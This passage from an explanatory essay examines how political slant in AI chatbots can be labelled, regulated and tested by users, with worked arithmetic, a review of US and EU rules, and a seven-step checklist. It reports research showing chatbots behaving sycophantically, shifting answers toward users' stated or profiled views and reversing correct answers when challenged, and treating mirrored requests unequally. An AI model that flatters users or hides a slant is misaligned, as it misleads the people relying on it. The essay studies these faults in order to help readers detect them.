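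Many news labels rate reliability rather than political lean. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the best-known of these, made by the company NewsGuard, in ordinary browsing. In the early summer of 2020, they offered a random group of Americans an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put a green shield beside links to reliable sites and a red one beside links to unreliable sites. In that group, 95% installed the extension and 80% still had it when checked again weeks later.

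The labels changed very little. Among the 968 people whose browsing the researchers could track, those with the extension visited unreliable sites about as much as those without it. In the wider survey of 3,337 people, the labels affected neither trust in the media nor belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects.

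Most participants had little room to improve, since more than 65% hadn't visited an unreliable site in the weeks before the experiment. Among the 10% of participants with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the labels were on and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the labels were removed. A rise that outlasts the labels would suggest that people had learned something about the sites. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the group was small.

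Readers would learn little about slant even from a reliability label that worked perfectly. CNN and Fox News both had green shields from NewsGuard, although each leaves out stories that the other covers. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* lists the nine criteria for NewsGuard's 100-point score. They include not repeatedly publishing false content (22 points) and correcting errors (12.5), but not political lean. The two criteria most likely to penalise slant are responsible presentation of information (18) and responsible handling of the difference between news and opinion (12.5). A site that failed both but met all the others would score 69.5, above the pass mark of 60.

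The simplest label is the publisher's name. Nicholas Dias, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2020 that making the publisher more visible beside a headline did not effectively reduce belief in misinformation. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people may know too little about small outlets to infer anything from a name or logo. Users do know the names of chatbots, but they don't associate those names with a political side.

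### When disclosure makes advice worse

A disclosure can leave people worse off if it changes the behaviour of the person who makes it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in a 2005 experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers who had seen the jar close up suggested values, and some of them earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they inflated their suggestions further. The guessers discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the guessers had been warned, or they may have expected the guessers to discount their suggestions and raised them to compensate.

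Disclosure therefore helps only if the listener discounts the claim by more than the slant that disclosure adds. Suppose a lobbyist overstates the jobs from the tax credit by 8,000. After disclosing who pays him, he overstates them by 12,000, and his listener takes off 3,000. She probably feels well informed, but the figure she believes is now 9,000 too high instead of 8,000.

A notice under the text box could lead the people who run a chatbot to exaggerate, though not the chatbot itself. An operator who knows that users discount every answer can write a more slanted system prompt, and a company that has warned its users may feel less pressure to fix the slant. It is unknown whether either happens, since the coin experiment involved people advising people.

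Labels can also mislead people about unlabeled content. Spinde and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and others in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If a chatbot marked its answers on abortion as possibly slanted, users might assume its unmarked answers on taxes were neutral.

### Labels and disclosures for chatbots

None of the remedies available or proposed for chatbots supplies everything on the list.

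| Remedy | Direction | Size | Topic and version | Where a user would find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a text is AI-made | No | No | No | On the text or at the start of a chat |
| Reliability scores for cited sites | No | No | No | Beside the links, with a paid extension |
| Published system prompt | Sometimes | No | Version, if dated | On a company web page |
| Company bias score | Usually not | On the company's own scale | Version | In a research post |
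| Left-right rating of a chatbot | Yes, on average | Roughly | Only if the rater adds them | On the rater's site |
| Independent audit | If the auditor reports it | On the auditor's scale | Usually | In a report or the news |

A label identifying a text as AI-generated does not show its political slant. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The label gave readers no reason to adjust their views in either direction, because an AI can write for any side. ChatGPT users already know they are reading AI-generated text, so such a label gives them no new information.

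Since May 2026, NewsGuard's extension has also worked inside ChatGPT and Gemini, where it shows a trust score next to every source they cite. In an example from NewsGuard (2026), ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS in answer to a question about Ukrainian border crossings. The extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100, with the advice to "proceed with maximum caution".

This is useful against propaganda and against the fake local papers that NewsGuard found in election answers, provided it has rated them. But the score applies to the cited site, not the answer. A chatbot can draw on five excellent newspapers and pass on only the arguments for the tax credit. The user will still see five high scores, and may well trust the answer more than she would have without them. The extension also costs money, so the people who see the scores are probably those who already worry about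 their sources.

System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model, come closer to explaining slant. Anthropic publishes them for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after the "white genocide" episode. That July, users could read the instruction in Grok's prompt to treat media viewpoints as biased. Such an instruction is a good clue to the direction of slant, and comparing dated versions of a prompt can reveal a change before anyone has tested its effect.

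A published prompt shows only what the company asked for, though. Two models can respond quite differently to the same instruction to be even-handed, and slant from the training data or post-training doesn't appear in the prompt. Other businesses that build chatbots on the same model add their own instructions, which they may keep secret. Few users would read a published prompt before asking about a tax credit, but journalists and researchers do, and they can warn other users.

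The bias scores that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't show which side benefits, but both companies already have what they need to show it. Anthropic could report, for each of its 150 topics, how often the weaker essay was the Republican one and how often the Democratic one. OpenAI could separate answers that favour the left from those that favour the right. A user could then look up taxes or immigration and at least see which side the slant favours.

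Media raters could place chatbots on the same left-right scale as newspapers. Such a rating would be easy to understand and would correct the common assumption that a chatbot shares its owner's politics. Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search, for example, both leaned left in some tests. But the rating would be an average, so it could mislead a conservative whose chatbot has started to agree with her. A similar label also had little effect on readers in Spinde's experiment.

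Outside auditors can test far more answers than any user, and unlike an AI developer, they don't depend on the result for sales. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an audit by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is alarming, but it does little to help users correct for slant because it combines three faults. A user who learns that an answer has probably failed in some respect can only trust it less.

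### What US rules require

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. It forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The second exception amounts to a disclosure rule, since it lets a developer slant a model as long as the user can easily find out. Publishing the system prompt might satisfy it.

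The White House budget office turned the order into instructions that December. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Vought (2025), tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. He doesn't define "readily accessible."

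An agency may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts, if it thinks the planned use requires them, but they aren't part of the guidance's minimum requirements. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated that minimum when it reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias. Vought suggests that agencies may want more documentation for models that face the public, but those documents would still go to the agency, not the public. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

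Agencies have since written their own versions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes beyond the minimum with a contract clause that requires vendors to test for political bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and to check every year that the system still complies. Vendors must give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality, and the department can ask to see the system prompts. This would provide most of what a good label needs, including the version and the date. But vendors give summaries of the test results only to the government, and only on request. Users get guidance on where the system is unreliable. The clause also does not cover contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate the department's facilities.

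In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted AI procurement rules that would have let the government test systems for bias without revealing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). In August 2026, Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to a later draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles".

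The final clause mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan judgments, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and vendors have seven days to report a material change that makes the output more biased. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come.

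The Pentagon issued its own guidance the next day. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance treats the White House principles as mandatory but gives Pentagon buyers template language they can adapt to each purchase. The same model may therefore have to meet different neutrality standards in different departments.

None of these rules requires anyone to make test results public. People outside government may still benefit if a company improves a model for federal buyers and sells the same model to everyone. People could benefit more directly if agencies published the summaries they collect, with the direction of any bias on each topic and the model version tested.

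### What EU rules require

Transparency duties under the European Union's AI Act have been in force since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes their purpose as helping people recognise AI systems and AI-made content. The duties don't require anyone to disclose an AI system's political slant.

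Users are most likely to notice the rule that a chatbot must tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a law firm's summary, explains that a line buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough. Developers must also put marks that software can detect in generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, and companies that have signed the voluntary code of practice must make their watermark detectors work with one another's by 2 February 2027. In June, the European Parliament adopted the package that brought the later dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the package's changes more cosmetic than real.

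The Act also requires a visible label on AI-generated text that someone publishes to inform the public about matters such as politics or health. The label isn't required if a competent person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it, or if the text is a chatbot's reply that only the user can see. A website that publishes a chatbot's unreviewed article on the tax credit must therefore label it, but a user who gets the same words in a private chat sees only that she is talking to an AI. Neither disclosure shows which side the text favours.

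Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, could produce more information about slant. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT would count as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish transparency reports. The risks the law covers include harm to public debate and elections, so an auditor could examine political slant.

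OpenAI has until the end of December to comply (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). It is too early to know whether auditors will measure slant or how much detail they will publish. The duties apply to search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the duties' scope to remain open until the Commission starts supervising. Data access may matter more than the audits, because researchers could see from real conversations how answers differ between users, which scripted prompts can only imitate.

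### Who does the labelling

The best argument for labels is that users can interpret a system's answers better when they know its slant. A user who knew that her chatbot leaned left on taxes could give extra weight to an answer that supported the case against a tax rise, as newspaper readers do with an endorsement that goes against the paper's usual politics. Labels also leave people free to use whatever system they like, including one that openly takes a side. And a label may embarrass a company into reducing its system's slant, even if users ignore the label.

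But whoever decides what the label shows may be slanted too. A rater who is somewhat left of centre will see a centrist chatbot as conservative. A user who corrects for the label then brings the rater's slant into her own beliefs. She is also less likely to notice it, because she trusts the rater to be neutral.

Governments have an interest in the result. The executive order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which has support mainly on the American left. The budget office left that example out when it restated the principle. The GSA's final clause lets the government include any other factors it chooses in its tests, and a later administration with different politics could use that power against different answers.

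Private raters have commercial interests. NewsGuard now offers its own chatbot, based on about 12,000 publishers it has rated reliable, so it competes with the systems whose sources it scores. This doesn't make its scores wrong. NewsGuard publishes its criteria, and at the time of Aslett's study it gave red shields to both the left-wing Daily Kos and the right-wing Gateway Pundit. But a rater can penalise outlets on both sides and still be stricter with one side.

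A label is harder to dismiss when people from both parties agree with it. In the 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, they mostly agreed on the direction of slant. A rater could base its label on such judgments and show the two parties' ratings separately, so that users could see where they differ. This would work better for questions of value than for questions of fact, on which both parties can be wrong.

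Labels on single answers would be the most useful, based on the arithmetic at the start of this section, but people can't rate millions of private conversations. Spinde and colleagues had six members of their group mark up four articles, and highlighted a phrase only if at least three members had picked it. They hope that software will eventually do this in the browser. For chatbots, that software would be another AI model, which may miss the same slant, since different models tend to be least even-handed on the same topics. Highlighting also can't show that an answer left out an argument, because it marks only words that are present.

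### Reducing the slant at its source

Developers could instead make the answers less slanted, which would also help people who never look at a label. The trusting reader of the tax-credit report, who assumes there is no slant, has a typical error of 9,200 jobs when slants have a standard deviation of 10,000. If the developer halved every slant without telling her, her error would fall to 6,000, with no effort or skill on her part. That is slightly less than the wary reader's error with an arrow that is always right.

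A smaller improvement would also help. If slants in job figures shrank by about 30%, as OpenAI's bias scores did with GPT-5, the trusting reader's error would fall to 7,200, which is also the wary reader's error when she knows the chatbot's average lean. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's scores don't measure errors in job figures.

Developers can reduce slant by choosing more balanced examples for post-training, instructing the model to be even-handed, or controlling which pages it retrieves. NewsGuard's chatbot takes the last approach, but Truth Search has given left-leaning answers from conservative sources, so the choice of sources doesn't fully determine the slant of the answers.

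Anyone who reduces a model's slant has to decide what counts as neutral, just as a labeller does, but their mistakes are harder to see. A user can ignore a bad label, but she can't undo a change to the model or see how it would have answered before. Some changes also improve the tone more than the content. Readers in the study by Westwood and colleagues trusted neutral-sounding answers more, but if such an answer still leaves out the best argument against the tax credit, the reader has one less reason to be suspicious and is no better informed.

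Outside tests are therefore necessary even if companies try to reduce the slant themselves. An auditor could compare the old and new versions of the model on factual questions with known answers, and count how often each version leaves out arguments that either side considers important. Companies could use the results to fix the model, and raters could use them to label any slant that remains.

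## How a user can test an answer for slant

A user can test an answer to a political question herself in seven steps, without waiting for auditors. Experiments support some of the steps individually, but nobody seems to have tested whether people who follow all seven end up closer to the truth.

### 1. Write down a view first

Before opening the chatbot, the user takes a minute to write down what she thinks, why, and how sure she is. On the tax credit she might write "no extra jobs, give or take 10,000, because firms would have hired anyway". She can then see afterwards how far the answer has moved her, though not whether it was slanted. *What's the Difference?* (2026) measured an AI's influence in the same way. Participants diagnosed a set of symptoms and rated their confidence before they heard the AI's recommendation, and the researchers compared their first and final decisions.

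Answering first may also make people rely less on the AI. Designers call features that make people think before accepting advice "cognitive forcing". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that such features may reduce overreliance but take effort. No experiment has shown that they help against political slant. Answering first could even backfire by giving the user a position to defend, so she should also note what evidence would change her mind.

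### 2. Ask without revealing a side

"How many jobs would this tax credit create?" is a better prompt than "I think this tax credit is a waste of money." *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) rewrote each of 40 yes/no questions without clear answers as ten statements making or denying the same claim. Two AI graders then scored three models' replies for sycophancy. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a bare statement.

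The questions were about hobbies, relationships and health, so the result may not carry over fully to politics. But the remedy is easy to use, and it worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. That instruction can overcorrect or do too little. When models judged disputes involving the user in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), it turned GPT-4.1 against the user and left a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, overwhelmingly on the user's side.

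A neutral question isn't enough if the chatbot already has information about the user from earlier chats, so a more reliable test uses a new chat with memory and personal instructions switched off. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, a description of the user's political type shifted the answers of all 13 models even when the user expressed no opinion. The AI judges found that 20% of those answers left out one side's facts, compared with 28% when the user stated an opinion and 9% when the models had no information about the user. Slant from a profile may therefore be harder to spot than slant from a stated opinion. One model, Kimi K2.5, shifted its answers away from stated opinions, so a user who has revealed her view can't assume that the answer leans toward it.

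The 9% also shows that a user who hides her side removes only the slant she causes, not the model's own.

### 3. Repeat the request with the sides reversed

To look for the model's own slant, the user can send it a pair of mirrored prompts, each in a new chat:

- "Make the strongest case that Congress should pass a tax credit for employers who hire new workers."
- "Make the strongest case that Congress should reject a tax credit for employers who hire new workers."

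She then compares the answers on refusals, length, hedging and strength of argument. The side that got better treatment on a measure earns a point, and the side with more points wins the pair. If the chatbot refuses only one of the requests, that decides the pair. Differences in length of less than a fifth don't count. Here is how she might score two invented answers:

| | Case for the credit | Case against it | Point to |
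|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, or answered a milder question | No | No | Neither |
| Length | 310 words | 290 words | Neither |
| Sentences that undercut the case she asked for | 1 | 4 | For |
| Arguments backed by a named study or a figure | 4 | 2 | For |

In this pair, the credit's supporters score two points and the other side scores none, although the answers are almost equally long. Anthropic warns that comparing length alone would miss this kind of difference.

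Comparing the two answers can expose a slant that neither reveals alone. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how GPT-5.5 responded when asked to criticise Christianity and Islam. The model made ten charges against Christianity's teachings and institutions. For Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack" and offered five narrower charges against certain laws, extremist movements and interpretations. Both answers noted that believers are diverse, and a reader who saw only one might find it reasonable.

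Phan and colleagues compared models on 50 pairs of subjects, such as Karl Marx and Adam Smith. No commercial model scored above 47.4% on their measure of symmetrical rhetoric. The measure is strict, and some of the paired subjects may deserve different treatment, so a user gets a better test by asking about a single proposal twice, with the sides reversed.

If the evidence for the credit is stronger, an honest chatbot will write a better case for it, so a better case doesn't by itself show slant. The test therefore works best on questions of value, or where experts are evenly divided. It can also miss slant, because a chatbot that gives two equally vague answers will score the same on both. The user also has to score the answers herself, and her own politics may affect the scores.

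#### How many pairs it takes

A user can learn very little about slant from one pair of answers. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers. If it had done so at random, with no slant, about half of all pairs (2 × 0.46 × 0.54) would still have had an acknowledgment in only one of the two answers.

Suppose the user writes 12 differently worded pairs about the credit, and nine favour its supporters, two favour its opponents and one is a tie. A sign test gives the probability that a chatbot with no slant would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction. It leaves out the tie and treats the other 11 pairs as coin tosses:

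p = 2 × (55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 134/2,048 ≈ 0.065

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get nine, ten and eleven heads in 11 tosses. A nine-to-two split just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, even though it looks lopsided. The chatbot's true rate of favouring the supporters could be anywhere from 48% to 98%.

A small test is also likely to miss a real slant. If a chatbot favoured the supporters in 70% of pairs, a test of 11 pairs would reach the 0.05 standard only about one time in nine. With 50 pairs, the user would detect the slant nearly four times in five, but she would have to read 100 answers.

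She can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would need, though. A split of nine to two is about seven times as likely from a chatbot that favours the supporters 70% of the time as from one that treats both sides equally. That is a fair reason to be cautious about this chatbot on this topic, provided she chose the pairs in advance and didn't stop because she liked the score.

Resending the same pair of prompts, or pressing "regenerate," is a poor substitute for rewording them. Amayuelas and colleagues found that a prompt's wording mattered just as much when they set the models' randomness to zero, so the differences between answers didn't come from chance.

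### 4. Ask for the strongest case against the answer

If the chatbot's answer is that the credit would add 20,000 jobs, the user can ask for the strongest case that this number is too high, and then for the strongest case that it is too low. This takes a couple of minutes and is the easiest way to find arguments that the first answer left out. She asks for both because she doesn't yet know which way the answer slants.

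The idea has good experimental support, though not from studies of chatbots. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston argued that people misjudge evidence because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments, one on social issues and one on impressions of personality, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased.

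Considering an alternative may not work by making people more accurate, however. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who do so may settle on a compromise between the two views, or feel less certain and give a more moderate answer. That helps when the first answer was too extreme and does harm when it was right. The user should therefore look for a specific fact or argument she had missed, and not change her view merely because an opposing case exists.

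A user could think of counter-arguments herself, but reading a supplied list can also help. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* supports giving people three arguments for the opposite view and asking them to think of more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which reasons why an AI might be wrong reduced overreliance on it. But a slanted chatbot may supply weak arguments against its own answer.

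Challenging the chatbot, unlike asking it for a case, may only show whether it yields to pressure. If it backs down, its original answer may still have been right. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites experiments by Laban and colleagues in which adding "Are you sure?" led models to reverse correct answers. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that another study found rebuttals with citations to be the most effective trigger of sycophancy.

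A chatbot could also present several views without being asked. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots that opposed or reinforced people's views, and suggests that talking with an opposing one before a discussion may help people reconsider. This is more promising than passive exposure to opponents on social media, which has hardened opinions in some studies. But the effect of chatbots with several personas on bias is understudied, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which proposes research on them.

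### 5. Open the sources and see who publishes them

A user can check an answer's links by opening each important source, reading its "About" page, and searching elsewhere for its owner and funding. This takes several minutes per source. It can reveal that the publisher is partisan, like the fake local papers that NewsGuard found, or that the page doesn't support the claim.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but the mere presence of citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants returned to the same tasks in a second part of the study. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, but they changed their answers in three. Their reasons for feeling more confident included seeing and checking sources and getting the same answer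 from ChatGPT several times.

The links also don't show everything the chatbot used. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly consulted Wikipedia when answering questions about politicians but rarely cited it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate its sources, it usually classed Wikipedia as untrustworthy.

Users can verify an answer's claims one by one or research the question from scratch. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes both approaches in its instructions to participants, who had 20 minutes to check an AI's answer by searching the web. Researching the question is better for detecting slant because it can turn up what the answer left out.

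When the answer is a number, a good independent source helps more than any amount of questioning the chatbot. One unslanted estimate as noisy as the chatbot's would cut the wary reader's typical error from 7,500 jobs to about 4,200. Such an estimate may not exist, but a user can start by looking for an official forecast or a review of past tax credits.

### 6. Compare a second system

A user can put the same question to another chatbot in a minute. If the answers disagree, at least one must be wrong or slanted. Agreement is much weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because the two systems may share a slant.

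Suppose that each system's slant has an SD of s and that any two slants have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average of m slants is the sum of m variances (s² each) and m(m − 1) covariances (ρs² each), divided by m². This simplifies to

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

More systems shrink only the second term. However many she asks, the shared part, ρs², remains. Here is what the reader gains from averaging five systems, if each has a slant with an SD of 10,000 jobs and its own unrelated noise with an SD of 5,000:

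| Systems and correlation of their slants | SD of the average slant (jobs) | Reader's typical error (jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| Five systems, ρ = 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Five systems, ρ = 0.2 | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| Five systems, ρ = 0.8 | 9,200 | 6,900 |

Nobody has measured ρ for political slant, but the last row is probably closer to the truth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting errors aren't political slants, so 0.77 is only a rough guide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, so comparing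 the two best systems may be a weaker check than comparing two others.

The political evidence supports the same conclusion. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from a Swiss voting guide. On the main political dimension, the models varied less than members did within four of the six parties. When the models were given real referendum questions instead, their answers shifted from the centre-left to the centre.

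Comparing AI systems could help more on subjects where they are known to differ, as Grok and the others do on migration. On other subjects, a newspaper whose political leaning the user knows is a better second source than another chatbot, because the user has some idea how to correct for the newspaper's slant.

### 7. Decide how far to move

The user now returns to what she wrote at the start. For each change in her view, she names the fact or argument that caused it. If she can't name one, the change may have come from the answer's wording or confidence, and she should go back to her first view. No experiment supports this rule, but it takes little time and helps her notice changes she can't explain.

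An answer to a question of fact can pass the earlier steps and still be slanted. Unless she has a better source, she should still move her estimate only part of the way toward the chatbot's answer. If most of her mirrored pairs favoured the credit, she can lower the chatbot's jobs figure, but the pairs don't show by how much.

A user who asks whether the credit is fair can instead check whether she can state each side's best argument in a way its supporters would accept. Anthropic holds Claude to the same standard, which it calls the "Ideological Turing Test".

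### Signs of balance that prove little

A chatbot's claim to be neutral is almost no evidence that it is. Anthropic has trained Claude on self-descriptions such as "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible", and a model with that training will probably describe itself as fair whether or not it is. *SWAYed by False Premises* cites two studies in which sycophantic answers changed people's moral decisions even when the models claimed to be reasoning neutrally. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true neutrality impossible but describes eight ways to approximate it.

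Asking for neutrality can also make an answer less useful. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instruction to be even-handed, the models' rhetoric became more symmetrical, but their answers became less helpful to about the same degree.

A balanced tone is slightly better evidence, but order and emphasis can still favour a side. Saying that the credit "creates jobs, although it is expensive" leaves a different impression from saying that it "is expensive, although it creates jobs". *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that answers with arguments from both sides most often won high and roughly equal approval from each. That is good for trust, but both sides can approve of a wrong answer.

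An answer can be slanted if it gives two views equal space when the evidence favours one of them. If nine good studies found that similar credits created jobs and one found that they didn't, an answer with a paragraph for each view would favour the opponents. Phan and colleagues list this "false balance" among the ways a model can mislead while appearing objective. A user can look for it by asking how many studies support each view and how good they are, then checking a few of them.

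### Which steps are worth the effort

For an everyday question, it is enough to ask it plainly in a new chat and then ask for the strongest case against the answer. A user who plans to repeat a number from the answer should also open its source. This takes a few minutes, and the user doesn't need to know which way the chatbot leans.

When more depends on the answer, such as a vote on a ballot measure or an article for publication, it makes sense to write down a view first, try two or three mirrored pairs of questions, and spend 20 minutes with independent sources. It is also worth taking a minute to check a second chatbot for disagreements.

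The 12-pair test suits a journalist, a teacher or an organisation choosing a chatbot that many people will use. Reading and scoring all 24 answers would take over an hour at three minutes each. Most individual users would learn more about the tax credit by spending that hour on the evidence.
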